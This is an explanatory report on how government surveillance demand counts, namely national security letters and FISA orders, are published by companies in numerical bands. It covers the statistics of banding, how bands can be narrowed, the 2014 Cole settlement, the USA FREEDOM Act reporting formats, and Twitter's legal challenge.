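# Reporting secret-program figures in numerical bands and ranges

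## What a numerical band conceals and what it reveals

Numerical banding means publishing a secret number only as a fixed interval, or band, that contains it. Governments and companies use it to show the rough size of an activity without disclosing the exact count. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported receiving 0–249 national security demands from the US government between July and December 2025. For ordinary legal requests in the same six months, it gave exact counts, such as 224 requests for data other than the content of chats.

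Most national security demands on companies are of two kinds, both described in the appeals court decision *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023). With a national security letter (NSL), the FBI can demand records about a customer, such as a name or a list of calls, without a judge's approval, but never the content of messages. An NSL usually comes with a gag, which a senior FBI official can impose by certifying that disclosure may cause one of four harms, including danger to national security or to someone's life. A FISA order is a secret order or directive under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. It can compel a company to hand over the content of emails and files as well as data about them. A special court approves most such orders for surveillance inside the United States.

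Each demand targets one or more selectors, which are identifiers such as an email address or account name. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies and publishes national statistics on these powers. Its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) counts a letter that lists three email addresses as one NSL and three requests for information. Companies therefore report demands and affected accounts separately, and the two figures can differ greatly. For the second half of 2023, Google reported 0–499 FISA requests for content and 118,000–118,499 accounts.

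### Why the size can be secret when the program is not

Congress created these powers in public statutes, and ODNI publishes exact national totals, which ranged from 8,865 to 11,158 NSLs a year from 2023 to 2025. But the government keeps the exact count for each company secret. McCabe (2013), then acting head of the FBI's National Security Branch, explained why to the surveillance court in *Declaration of Andrew G. McCabe*. He argued that a national total does not help a spy or a terrorist choose an email service, but that separate figures for every service might, because a reader could compare them and move to one that the government is not watching. He also worried about a "mosaic", in which adversaries piece together many harmless-looking facts.

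Changes over time matter too. In the Twitter case, the FBI argued that even small rises and falls would show whether it was focusing its investigations on a platform. Bress and VanDyke both accepted the FBI's case, but the main opinion rests mostly on classified evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence is. The argument looks strongest for small counts. A foreign agent would want to know whether a little-used service has received no demands or three, but it is harder to see what the agent would gain from the last three digits of Google's account total.

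### Five choices in a banding rule

A banding rule has to specify how wide the bands are, where the first one starts, which categories to add together, what period a report covers, and how long the publisher must wait before publishing. Under the U.S. Code, companies can choose from four formats, with band widths of 100, 250, 500 or 1,000.

All the US bands start at zero, so the lowest band conceals whether a company received any demands at all. Bress and VanDyke give the example of a company with one FISA order for content, three for other data and no NSLs. If it reports in bands of 500, it must report 0–499 for all three. A first band of 1–499 would reveal that at least one demand had arrived, and adversaries could learn from a plain "0" that a whole type of surveillance was absent.

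This protection has a gap, because a company that has never received a demand is under no gag and can say so. Bellon, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters*, found that 13 of the 41 companies with data on NSLs stated that they had never received one. If a company reports "none" one year and "0–249" the next, readers will infer that it has received its first demand. Including zero in the band hides a first demand only if companies with nothing to report also use the band.

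A band that combines categories hides how many requests fall into each. OpenAI's figure covers NSLs and FISA orders together, so a reader cannot tell whether it reflects demands for customers' names or orders for the content of their accounts. AT&T's *Transparency Report* for the same six months lists NSLs separately, but in a band twice as wide, 0–499.

Narrower bands also come with longer reporting periods and longer delays. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, reports once a year and waits a year before it publishes. Its figure for 2024 was 0–99 demands, or no more than about 8 a month. OpenAI's 0–249 for half a year allows up to about 41 a month. Anthropic's figure sets a tighter limit, but it is at least a year old when readers see it, which makes it less useful to anyone trying to avoid surveillance.

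### How much a band tells

The US bands are fixed-width bands: their width is the same number of units at every size. Suppose that every value in a band of width *w* is equally likely. The best single guess is then the middle of the band, and the average squared distance from the middle is *w*²/12. The square root of that is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error:

standard deviation = *w*/√12

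This gives about 289 for a width of 1,000, 144 for 500, 72 for 250 and 29 for 100. The error cannot exceed half the width.

It is fair to assume that every number in a band is equally likely when the band is far from zero, but not in the lowest band. Bellon and colleagues found that the vast majority of companies report the lowest band for NSLs, and a small company is surely more likely to have received 3 demands than 243. Guessing the midpoint, about 125, for every company that reports 0–249 would probably give an estimate far too high for most of them.

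Fixed-width bands also conceal small counts the most and large ones hardly at all. A band of 500 fixes a count near 13,250 to within 2%, since the true value is at most 250 from the middle. But the same band reveals almost nothing about a count below 500, which could be 0, 2 or 480.

The upper edge of a proportional band is a fixed multiple *r* of its lower edge, so a band that starts at *a* ends at *ra*. Its natural midpoint is the geometric mean of the edges, *a*√*r*, and every value in the band lies within a factor of √*r* of that midpoint. This factor is about 3.2 when *r* is 10 and about 1.4 when *r* is 2, regardless of the size of the number being reported.

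Reporting only an order of magnitude places a figure in a band whose top is about ten times its bottom. A publisher who rounds down to a power of ten puts everything from 1,000 to 9,999 under "thousands". One who rounds to the nearest power of ten, measured in ratios, puts everything from about 316 to 3,162 there. Readers need to know which convention applies, because 5,000 falls under "thousands" when rounded down but under "tens of thousands" when rounded to the nearest power.

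The table compares the two types of band for four counts. The spread is the highest value in the band divided by the lowest.

| Exact count | Fixed-width band (500) | Spread | Proportional band (ratio 10) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0–499 | no limit | 1–9 | about 10 |
| 700 | 500–999 | 2.0 | 100–999 | about 10 |
| 13,250 | 13,000–13,499 | 1.04 | 10,000–99,999 | about 10 |
| 118,250 | 118,000–118,499 | 1.004 | 100,000–999,999 | about 10 |

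Proportional bands hide growth well. A count can double three times, from 1,000 to 8,000, without leaving its band. But a proportional band can't start at zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. A rule that uses these bands must either give zero a separate entry, which reveals whether the count is zero, or extend the lowest band to include it. Fixed-width bands that start at zero hide whether the count is zero.

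### How bands leak

Readers can often narrow a band by combining it with other information, and sometimes the next report in the series is enough. Suppose a company receives 497 demands in one half-year and 503 in the next, so it reports 0–499 and then 500–999. A reader who has good reason to think that the count never moves by more than 10 can conclude that the first number was at least 490 and the second at most 509. The two reports together reduce the possible values for each number from 500 to ten.

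Google reported 500–999 FISA requests for content in every half-year from 2011 through 2018, but the figure dropped to the 0–499 band from January 2019. Meanwhile, the number of accounts rose from 63,000–63,499 in the second half of 2018 to 69,500–69,999 in the first half of 2019. Dividing accounts by requests gives at most 127 accounts per request before the change of band and at least 139 after it. The average number of accounts per request therefore rose, whatever the exact values within the bands, but the figures don't show why.

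Bands reveal the trend of a large count even when the count doesn't happen to cross a nearby boundary. Between the first and second halves of 2023, Google's band for these accounts moved from 115,000–115,499 to 118,000–118,499, so the number rose by between 2,501 and 3,499. That is fairly close to the kind of incremental change the FBI wanted to keep from adversaries.

Overlapping bands for the same quantity leak by intersection. If one document puts a number at 200–299 and another puts it at 250–499, the number is in 250–299. The effect can be stronger when the reports cover different periods. Imagine a company that publishes bands of 250 for each half-year and also a band of 100 for the whole year:

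- first half: 0–249
- second half: 250–499
- whole year: 700–799

If the first half is in the 0–249 band, the second is in the 250–499 band, and together they total at least 700, then the first must be at least 201 and the second at least 451. This narrows each band from 250 possible values to 49. Congress prevented this kind of narrowing for US companies. The U.S. Code lets them report "using one of the following structures", so they cannot publish the same demands in two formats.

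Other known facts can also narrow a band. In October 2016, after the FBI lifted the gag on a single letter, Google changed its NSL figure for the second half of 2015 from 0–499 to 1–499. As more gags ended, Google raised the lower ends of more bands, and it came to report 23–499 for the second half of 2018. That band is only slightly narrower, with 477 possible values instead of 500, but it rules out zero, the value the band's designers took most care to keep possible.

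The last route is to subtract the published parts from a total. If a company publishes 1,012 demands of all kinds and 1,000 criminal demands, it has disclosed 12 national security demands. The FBI anticipated this in 2013, when it let companies publish a single total combining criminal and national security demands. McCabe told the court that a company publishing this total could not also publish its criminal demands or its NSLs separately.

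Subtracting from a published total can narrow bands too. Suppose three companies report 0–249, 0–249 and 250–499, and the government publishes an exact total of 980 for the three. The bands allow at most 997, so no company can be more than 17 below the top of its band. The total reveals this much only because it is close to the maximum, and a total of 600 would not have narrowed any of the three bands.

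The method becomes powerful when there are enough totals. The US Census Bureau withholds employment figures for most combinations of county and industry to protect confidentiality. In *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns*, Eckert, Fort and colleagues (2020) estimated the missing figures with linear programming, a technique for finding numbers that satisfy many constraints at once. Their constraints were that the parts had to add up to the published totals.

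The published bands and the official national total have so far not been enough to work out each company's exact count of national security demands, because too many recipients' figures are missing. Bellon and colleagues added up the upper edges of all the company bands they could collect, and the official national total for national security letters (NSLs) was still higher. Many recipients publish nothing, and the researchers also had to leave out the reports of 17 companies that gave only merged figures for all national security demands.

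### Hiding a number and being unsure of it

The publisher of a band knows the number and withholds it. That distinguishes a band from the similar-looking error range around an estimate, such as the margin on an opinion poll, where nobody knows the number.

A figure's format is a poor guide to its accuracy. ODNI reported an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025 under Section 702, the part of FISA that covers foreigners abroad. Counts that aren't labeled as estimates can also be wrong. Bellon and colleagues noticed that ODNI had published a count of 39,214 requests for information in national security letters for 2021, when the correct number was 31,825.

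The width of a band does not indicate how accurate the underlying count is. Google first reported that FISA requests in the first half of 2013 had affected 9,500–9,999 accounts. In 2017 it corrected this to 14,000–14,499, nine bands higher.

Suppose twelve companies each report 500–999 demands, and someone adds the bands together. If the companies counted correctly, the total must lie between 6,000 and 11,988. If the twelve counts are also independent and evenly spread within their bands, the standard deviation of the total is only 500. The limits don't depend on these two extra assumptions, but the standard deviation does.

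Sometimes a publisher has only a rough estimate of the number it is concealing with a band. If the estimate is 480, give or take 40, the true number could fall in either 0–499 or 500–999. Letters and court orders seldom cause this problem because someone can count them. For quantities that the publisher has to estimate, a banding rule also needs to cover values near an edge, for example by requiring the publisher to report the higher band or name both.

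## From full secrecy to bands of a thousand, June 2013 to January 2014

Before 2013, companies that published counts of government demands included only criminal ones, such as search warrants and grand jury subpoenas. McCabe explained to the surveillance court that two separate rules kept the rest secret. FISA orders were classified, generally at the Secret level, and the FBI also classified the total number each company received. NSLs were unclassified, but gag orders stopped companies from revealing them.

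The first bands came from a private arrangement that covered NSLs but left FISA orders wholly secret. In January 2013 the FBI told Google that it would not enforce the gag requirements if the company published its yearly numbers of NSLs and affected accounts in bands of 1,000. Microsoft got the same terms in March. Andrew Weissmann, the FBI's general counsel, reserved the right to change his mind. He also wrote that the risk depended partly on how many other companies published such figures, so his consent set no precedent.

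Full secrecy became much harder to defend in June 2013. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked documents about the agency's surveillance programs. On June 6, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* used them to report that a program called PRISM gave the NSA direct access to the servers of Google, Microsoft and other companies. The companies denied it, but they could not say how many orders they had received.

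On June 11, Google's chief legal officer asked the attorney general and the FBI director for permission to publish totals that included FISA requests. In *Asking the U.S. government to allow Google to publish more national security*, Drummond (2013) argued that secrecy about the numbers was feeding the speculation and that the real figures would be far lower than the press had claimed. He added that publishing the NSL bands had done no harm.

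### The government's first offer

The FBI was already willing to allow some disclosure. On June 14 it told Microsoft and Facebook that they could publish a single total for all the demands they received from any US authority, from local police subpoenas to FISA orders. Yahoo received the same permission three days later. The total had to cover six months and be reported in bands of 1,000. The companies could also publish a similar figure for the number of accounts affected.

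For the second half of 2012, Microsoft reported 6,000 to 7,000 demands affecting 31,000 to 32,000 accounts. Facebook reported 9,000 to 10,000 demands affecting 18,000 to 19,000 accounts, or at most about one account for every 58,000 monthly users. These totals were good evidence that the government was not using legal orders to collect data on most users.

McCabe told the court that the figures were safe to publish because the categories were merged. Criminal demands were so numerous that readers could not detect the arrival of FISA orders, or even a significant rise in them. The bands may have mattered less, because Yahoo published an exact total of 40,322 accounts that could include national security demands, and McCabe cited it without objecting in the public part of his declaration.

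Companies could instead keep publishing exact figures for criminal requests and report NSLs separately, once a year in bands of 1,000, but they could then publish nothing about FISA orders.

LinkedIn (2013) rejected both choices after months of talks with the FBI. With a merged total, readers could not tell whether a company had mostly answered police subpoenas or had given intelligence agencies the emails of thousands of people. Merging also meant giving up exact criminal figures, so a small company with 80 criminal requests would have to replace that number with 0–999. Reporting NSLs separately avoided this loss but left out FISA orders, which were the subject of the news reports.

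Microsoft (2013) published the merged total in June but complained that it did not give the public enough for an informed debate. By late September, the company's reports again excluded national security orders.

### The arguments before the surveillance court

In its first motion, filed on June 18, Google (2013) asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to declare that it could publish its total number of FISA requests and the total number of accounts they covered. It proposed to report both in the bands of 1,000 that it already used for NSLs. Microsoft filed a similar motion the next day. The court gave the government six extensions of its deadline to reply so that the two sides could negotiate, but the talks failed.

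On August 29, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that the government would publish yearly national totals for each type of FISA authority. In its amended motion of September 9, Google (2013) asked to publish its own totals for the same categories. By McCabe's count, this changed Google's request from two banded figures to eight exact ones. Microsoft also wanted to separate orders for content from orders for other data. Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn filed similar motions that month.

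The companies first argued that FISA did not forbid these disclosures. The law requires a company to help with surveillance in a way that protects "its secrecy". Facebook's *Motion for Declaratory Judgement* (2013) interprets this as the secrecy of each individual operation. Facebook had more than a billion users, so no user could learn from a total that they were a target. Microsoft accepted that this might not hold for a provider with only a few subscribers.

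The companies argued that if the law did forbid the disclosures, it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government must normally show that a ban on speech about a particular subject is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The companies agreed that national security was such an interest but argued that a ban on totals was too broad, especially when the government was about to publish national totals itself.

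The U.S. Department of Justice replied on September 30, in its *Response of the United States to Motions for Declaratory Judgment* (2013), that the companies had misunderstood the danger. Relying on McCabe's argument, it said company totals would help adversaries choose unwatched services, even if the totals exposed no individual target. Adversaries could also plant false information on a service they knew the government was watching, or infer when it had become able to collect data from a new one. It added that if the court allowed five companies to publish, others would ask to do the same, giving adversaries a more complete picture of government surveillance.

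The lawyers also questioned whether exact counts of FISA orders would help refute the reports of direct access. The doubt was reasonable, because a count of orders cannot show whether an agency has some other way into a company's servers. But the companies also wanted to show how few of their users the orders affected, and the counts were clearly relevant to that.

The government asked the judges to defer to the executive branch's decision to classify the data. It also argued that the court had no power to rule on other barriers to publication, such as the secrecy agreements that some company employees had signed.

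Much of the government's evidence was secret even from the companies, which asked the court to strike the hidden passages unless their lawyers could read them. In their *Reply in Support of Motion to Strike* (2013), they argued that the government had cited no case in which a court let it justify a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, with evidence the other side could not challenge. They also pointed to a footnote that the government had classified as Secret and later released, which suggested that it was classifying too much. The two sides settled before the court ruled on the motions to publish.

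### The Cole letter

On January 27, 2014, Deputy Attorney General James Cole wrote to the general counsels of the five companies. His letter, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2014) to the court, gave companies two ways to report, both of which allowed exact figures for criminal demands.

Under option one, a company could also publish six national security figures, each in bands of 1,000 starting with 0–999:

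- NSLs received
- customer accounts affected by NSLs
- FISA orders for content
- customer selectors targeted under FISA content orders
- FISA orders for data other than content
- customer selectors targeted under those non-content orders

Under option two, a company could publish only two national security figures, each in bands of 250 starting with 0–249. These were the combined total of NSLs and FISA orders and the total number of selectors they targeted.

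| Terms | Criminal demands | NSLs | FISA orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2013, merged | in one total with NSLs and FISA orders, bands of 1,000 | in the same total | in the same total |
| Summer 2013, separate | exact | bands of 1,000 | nothing |
| January 2014, option one | exact | bands of 1,000 | bands of 1,000, with content separate |
| January 2014, option two | exact | in one total with FISA orders, bands of 250 | in the same total |

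Option two suited companies that received few demands. Under option one, a company that had received 40 NSLs and 10 FISA orders would report 0–999 for NSLs and 0–999 for each of the two kinds of FISA order, so the total could be as high as 2,997. Under option two it would report a single range of 0–249, but this merged total would not show whether any of the demands were for content. For a company with thousands of selectors, the narrower band mattered less and the separate categories were more informative.

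In June, Google had asked to publish two FISA figures in bands of 1,000. Option one let it publish four in bands of the same width. Yet in September McCabe had told the court that publishing even the two original figures could be expected to cause "serious damage" to national security. Cole did not explain why the government's view of the risk had changed, writing only that the new terms struck an appropriate balance between security and transparency. The delays he attached to FISA data may partly explain the change, since Google's first motion had not proposed any.

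In a footnote to the non-content category, Cole also left open how companies would report any bulk collection of telephone records that continued. That was to depend on how the government restructured the program, as President Obama had ordered. Counts of orders measure such programs poorly, because a single order can cover the records of a vast number of customers.

### Delays and the New Capability Order

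Companies could publish their NSL and FISA figures every six months. The FISA figures, unlike the NSL figures, had to be at least six months old, so a report published on July 1, 2015, would give FISA data for the period that ended on December 31, 2014. Cole set out these timing rules under option one but did not mention them under option two, even though option two's merged total included FISA orders.

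A longer delay of two years applied to what Cole called a "New Capability Order". This was the first FISA order a company received for a particular platform, product or service, whether the company had developed it or bought it. The government also had to designate the order as such, on the ground that disclosing it would reveal surveillance of the service that the public did not know about. An order received in the second half of 2014 would be left out of the company's July 2015 report and would first appear in a report on January 1, 2017.

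The longer delay did not apply to a new version of an existing public product if the company had already disclosed FISA orders of the same type for that product. Without this exception, the government could have treated every software update as a new capability.

The two-year delay hides when surveillance of a service began, which a band often cannot do. A company might report 0–999 selectors for years and then buy a popular messaging service. If the government served an order covering 3,000 selectors on that service, the company's figure would jump to the 3,000–3,999 band or higher, and with only the ordinary six-month delay, readers would soon see it. They would suspect that the government had begun to monitor the new service, and anyone with something to hide could leave it. Wider bands would hide this jump, but they would make every other figure less informative. A two-year delay hides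 the new order whatever its size and leaves the rest of the report unchanged.

These delays can leave the true number outside the published band. In this example, the company would keep reporting 0–999 while the government targeted more than 3,000 selectors. A company could warn readers that its report "may or may not" omit delayed orders, but it could not confirm that it had received one. Readers therefore had to treat every FISA band as excluding any orders that the government had chosen to delay.

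Cole's wording also left some doubt about whether the two-year delay covered later orders for the same service. He applied the delay to data about "the first order", but wrote that a type of order would stop being new only after that data had been published. If the delay covered only the first order, a second could appear in a report 18 months earlier and reveal the surveillance the rule was meant to hide.

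### A settlement without a ruling

The FBI's 2013 permissions were promises not to enforce the secrecy rules, and Weissmann had noted that the FBI could not cancel a court order. The January settlement had a firmer legal basis. The Director of National Intelligence declassified the companies' data, but only in the forms Cole's letter allowed. A company could therefore publish a band of 0–999 FISA orders while the exact number remained classified. The government told the court that it would no longer treat such disclosures as a breach of the rules on classified data.

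In return, the companies dropped their cases "without prejudice", which left them free to sue again. The court did not decide whether they had a First Amendment right to publish exact numbers or narrower bands.

The U.S. Department of Justice also said that Cole's terms set the limits for "other similarly situated companies". This made a letter negotiated with five companies the government's rule for the whole industry, without a vote in Congress or a court ruling. Twitter, not one of the five, later challenged the limits in court.

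Most early reactions were favorable. Holland (2014) reported in *Gov't, Internet companies reach deal on disclosure* that the five companies called the deal "a very positive step" but wanted Congress to go further. Apple, which had filed a brief supporting the companies, also welcomed the new rules and published its first figures under them the same day. The five companies published theirs in early February.

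Civil liberties groups welcomed the deal but wanted more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) noted that neither option let a provider say it had received zero NSLs. The American Civil Liberties Union called the deal "a victory for transparency" but said it had only partially lifted the gag on the companies. Alex Abdo, one of its lawyers, told Holland that Congress should make the government itself publish basic information about the full extent of its surveillance.

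## The four reporting formats of the USA FREEDOM Act, 2015

Sixteen months after the settlement, Congress did part of what Abdo had asked. The *USA FREEDOM Act of 2015*, which became law on June 2 of that year, requires the government to publish national surveillance statistics annually. It also put the companies' bands into statute for the first time, in what is now 50 U.S.C. § 1874.

Section 1874 applies to anyone under a nondisclosure requirement that came with an NSL, a FISA order or a FISA directive. The government issues directives under Section 702 to make companies help with surveillance. The surveillance court approves rules for the whole program for a year, so the government doesn't need a separate order for each target. A company can report these demands in one of four formats, and the table shows the most recent periods each could cover in a report published on January 1, 2027.

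| Band | Categories | NSLs from | FISA orders from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | separate, with non-content selectors split by legal authority | July–December 2026 | January–June 2026 |
| 500 | separate | July–December 2026 | January–June 2026 |
| 250 | all demands in one total, all selectors in another | July–December 2026 | July–December 2026 |
| 100 | all demands in one total, all selectors in another | all of 2025 | all of 2025 |

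### The price of a narrower band

A company that moves from bands of 1,000 to bands of 500 gives up only the breakdown of non-content selectors by legal authority. The breakdown has three categories: devices that record whom a person contacts, continuing orders for call records, and orders for other business records. It partly answered the question Cole had left open about telephone records, but the provisions behind the last two categories lapsed in March 2020, when the law on business records largely returned to its October 2001 wording. Both formats have the same periods and delays, so companies now have little reason to choose the wider band.

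Reports in bands of 250 give less detail about type than reports in bands of 500, but they combine NSLs and FISA orders from the previous 180 days. Reports with separate categories can also cover NSLs from the previous 180 days, but their FISA figures must come from a 180-day period that ended at least 180 days before publication. One such report can therefore pair NSLs from one half-year with FISA orders from the half-year before, so adding the two figures does not give the total for any single period.

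Reporting in bands of 100 also delays publication. The report must cover a full year that ended at least a year before publication, so even on the earliest permitted date, the demands in it are between one and two years old.

Two of these 180-day periods leave out five or six days of the year, while companies such as Google and OpenAI publish figures for January to June and July to December. Read literally, "the previous 180 days" would also require a company to publish on the day its period ended, but the House Judiciary Committee (2015) accepted in its report on the bill, *Uniting and Strengthening America by Fulfilling Rights and Ensuring Effective Discipline*, that companies might need some time between the end of a period and publication.

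### One company in four formats

Suppose a company receives 30 NSLs on 45 selectors, 12 content orders on 620 selectors and 3 non-content orders on 5 selectors in one half-year, and no selector appears twice. In the next half-year it receives the same numbers, all on new selectors. The company has then received 45 demands on 670 selectors in each half-year, and 90 demands on 1,340 selectors over the year.

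| Figure | Exact | Bands of 1,000 | Bands of 500 | Bands of 250 | Bands of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSLs | 30 | 0–999 | 0–499 | | |
| NSL selectors | 45 | 0–999 | 0–499 | | |
| Content orders | 12 | 0–999 | 0–499 | | |
| Content selectors | 620 | 0–999 | 500–999 | | |
| Non-content orders | 3 | 0–999 | 0–499 | | |
| Non-content selectors | 5 | 0–999 | 0–499 | | |
| All demands | 45, or 90 a year | | | 0–249 | 0–99 |
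| All selectors | 670, or 1,340 a year | | | 500–749 | 1,300–1,399 |

With bands of 1,000, the company reports 0–999 on every line, so a reader can't distinguish it from a company that received a single national security letter (NSL). Bands of 500 reveal that the government targeted at least 500 selectors for the content of their communications. Bands of 250 give a narrower range for the total number of selectors, but all of them could have come from NSLs, which can't be used to obtain content. The yearly report is the most precise, showing that the company received at most 99 demands in the year and giving the number of selectors to within about 4%, but it also doesn't show what the government asked for.

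The company chooses the format, so it can choose the one that reveals least. A firm embarrassed by its 620 content selectors could report in bands of 1,000 without showing that the number was above zero.

The selector figures also depend on how a company counts. The government may ask about one phone number and receive data on four accounts, or ask about three email addresses that all belong to one account. The House Judiciary Committee wrote that in such cases a company may report the number of accounts on which it returned data. If the 620 content selectors in the example belonged to only 480 accounts, the company could report 0–499 instead of 500–999.

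The yearly total raises a second counting problem because surveillance of one account can continue from one half-year into the next. If the government targeted the same 670 selectors in both halves of the year, a company that counted each selector once would report 600–699, while one that added its two half-year counts would report 1,300–1,399. Section 1874 has no rule on this, so two companies with identical demands could publish yearly figures that differ by a factor of two.

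### Why a company must choose one format

The one-format rule stops readers from combining overlapping bands. Suppose the company in the example published in bands of both 500 and 250. The first report would show at least 500 content selectors, and the second would show at most 749 selectors in total. Readers could infer that content selectors number between 500 and 749 and make up at least two-thirds of the total, which is the kind of information the combined format is meant to hide.

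Adding the yearly report would narrow the figures further. If the company received at most 99 demands of all kinds in the year, it received at most 99 NSLs in either half, which leaves 100 possible values for each half's NSL count instead of 500. The yearly total would also be at least 1,300 selectors, and since neither half-year can exceed 749, each must have had at least 551.

Under the rule, a company can still change format between reports, because it chooses a format for the demands that each report covers. If it used bands of 500 for the first half-year and 250 for the second, a reader who assumed that its numbers were steady could combine the two reports in the same way. The result would be an estimate, and it would be wrong if the numbers had changed.

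### What Congress changed in Cole's terms

The Act kept both of the bands in Cole's letter and added a narrower version of each.

| Term | Cole letter, 2014 | § 1874, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate categories | bands of 1,000 | bands of 1,000 or 500 |
| Combined total | bands of 250 | bands of 250, or of 100 for a full year |
| Second figure for NSLs | accounts affected | selectors targeted |
| FISA delay, separate categories | six months | 180 days |
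| FISA delay, combined total | not stated | none for bands of 250, one year for bands of 100 |
| First order for a new service | two years, if the government designates the order | 540 days, without any designation |

The Act shortened the delay for new services to 540 days but also made it more automatic. The delay applies whenever a company receives its first order for a platform, product or service, unless it is just a new version of one that is already public. Cole's example involved an order from the second half of 2014. Under the Act, the company could have disclosed it between late December 2015 and late June 2016, depending on the order's date, instead of in January 2017.

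Congress did not fix the weakness in Cole's wording about later orders for the same service. The 540-day delay covers "such new order or directive", which means the first order for a service and not later ones. If a company receives its first order for a messaging service on January 10, 2026, and another on March 10, the second can appear in a report in late December 2026, but the first must stay out until July 4, 2027. If the second order is large enough to change the reported band, readers could learn of the surveillance six months before the first order becomes reportable.

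A larger gap is that the combined formats have no special delay for new services. A company that reports in bands of 250 could receive its first order for a new service on December 20, 2026, and include it in a report on January 1. If that order targeted 3,000 selectors, the company's total would rise by twelve bands, the kind of jump that Cole's delay was meant to hide. The committee restated the 18-month delay for the two formats with separate categories but did not explain why the other formats lacked one.

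### No published reason for the widths

The committee wrote that it had modeled the provision on the January 2014 settlement and meant to capture reporting "as it was agreed to in the settlement". This explains the bands of 1,000 and 250 but not those of 500 and 100, which were not in Cole's letter. The committee's explanation of the section lists all four widths without giving a reason for any of them.

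The committee held no hearings on the bill, although it had held three on the surveillance programs in the previous Congress. It approved the text on April 30, 2015, by 25 votes to 2, after rejecting two amendments unrelated to company reports. The bill's main purpose was to end the bulk collection of telephone records, and Congress had little time because the law behind that program would expire on June 1.

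The band widths look more like the result of bargaining than of a risk calculation. Less than two years after McCabe's warning about publishing two FISA figures in bands of 1,000, Congress allowed every company to publish four in bands of 500. Nobody has published an analysis showing that bands of 500 are safer than bands of 400, or that bands of 1,000 would protect anything more, though the government may have had classified reasons to think 500 was safe.

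Congress has not reconsidered the numbers since. It amended § 1874 in 2018, but only to add a missing comma and to correct "comply in the into" to "comply into".

### Voluntary reports and private agreements

Reporting under § 1874 is voluntary (a person under a gag "may" report), so a company's silence is not evidence that it has received no demands. This seriously limits the rule as a tool of public oversight. The published bands come only from companies that chose to report, and these may differ from the rest.

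Subsection (c) lets the government and a company agree to publish the information at another time or in another form, which could mean narrower bands, exact numbers or a shorter delay. But the government can refuse, which leaves the company with the four formats unless it goes to court, as Twitter did. An agreement could also bring back the problem of overlapping bands if it let a company republish demands it had already reported in a standard format.

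Reporting rules in other countries vary in legal force. Canada's government issued voluntary guidelines on transparency reports in 2015. The British system is closer to the American one, because secrecy is the default and statistics are an exception. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes it a crime for a communications company to reveal an interception warrant without authority, but 2018 regulations let companies publish statistics on the number of warrants they have helped carry out.

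### After the lapse of Section 702

The four formats were still law in early December 2026, although one of the main powers they cover had lapsed. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* that all of FISA's Title VII, which includes Section 702, ended automatically on June 12, 2026. Section 1874 is in Title VI, so the repeal did not remove it.

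Companies still have directives and targeted selectors to report after the repeal. Directives issued before June 12 remain in effect until they expire, and the surveillance court approved another year of the program in March. Collection can therefore continue until March 17, 2027, as Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

If Congress does not renew Section 702, the published figures could change a great deal even if the bands stay the same. The government would generally need a separate court order for each target, as the Congressional Research Service noted, and would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Large companies would probably report far fewer content selectors, spread over more orders. The first full half-year without Section 702 would be July to December 2027. Companies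 using bands of 250 could report on that period in January 2028, but those using bands of 500 would have to withhold the FISA figures until late June.

Supporters of the program want to restore it before the new Congress meets in January. Senator Mike Rounds has described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Congress had still not settled the matter when *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) was published on December 4. The main disputes are whether to use the defense bill and whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Neither dispute concerns the bands, but a renewal could still affect which companies report, because one pending Senate bill would narrow the definition of the companies that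 must accept directives.

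## Twitter's attempt to publish narrower ranges, 2014 to 2024

Twitter took no part in the January 2014 settlement, but the Justice Department applied its terms to the company anyway. On April 1, nine weeks after the Cole letter, Twitter sent the FBI a two-page draft "Transparency Report" for July to December 2013 and asked which parts it could not lawfully publish. According to Bress and VanDyke, the draft gave the company's numbers of NSLs and FISA orders in three forms:

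- exact counts, including zero for any type of demand Twitter had not received
- separate bands of 100 for NSLs and for FISA orders, starting with 1–99
- combined bands of 25, starting with 1–24

Both sets of bands were a tenth as wide as Cole's bands of 1,000 and 250. They started at one, so a company with nothing to report could not use them. Twitter also wanted to compare its totals with those of the five companies in the settlement and to describe in words how much surveillance its users faced.

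The bands make most sense as fallbacks, because the exact counts would have made them redundant. Even without the exact counts, publishing both sets of bands together would have let readers narrow the ranges. If Twitter had reported 1–99 NSLs, 1–99 FISA orders and a combined total of 1–24, readers would have known that it received between 1 and 23 of each.

The FBI replied five months later, on September 9, 2014, that the report contained classified information because it gave specific numbers, including fractions and percentages, and separated the types of demand. The objection to percentages made sense, since a company's number of users is often public and can be used to convert a percentage into a count. On a service with 250 million users, "0.00004% of accounts" is 100 accounts.

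The FBI suggested that Twitter could instead tell users that "only an infinitesimally small percentage" of them was affected. This would have let the company reassure users without giving them any way to check the claim. The phrase could describe either 100 or 10,000 accounts out of 250 million, so it is less informative than the bands Twitter was already allowed to use. The 0–249 band, for example, rules out 10,000.

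Twitter sued on October 7, 2014. Twitter's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment* (2014) argues that the government was describing its own surveillance at length while preventing companies from giving their own account. It adds that the government had shown no authority to impose the settlement's formats on companies that were not party to it. Congress largely answered the second point in June 2015 by writing the bands into law. Twitter amended its complaint and continued the suit because the statutory bands were still much wider than the ones it wanted.

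### The judge's change of mind

In November 2016 the government asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. It relied on two declarations, one public and one classified, by Michael Steinbach, then head of the FBI's National Security Branch. The trial judge found that neither declaration justified the limits (Gonzalez Rogers, 2017, *Order Denying Government's Motion for Summary Judgment Without Prejudice*).

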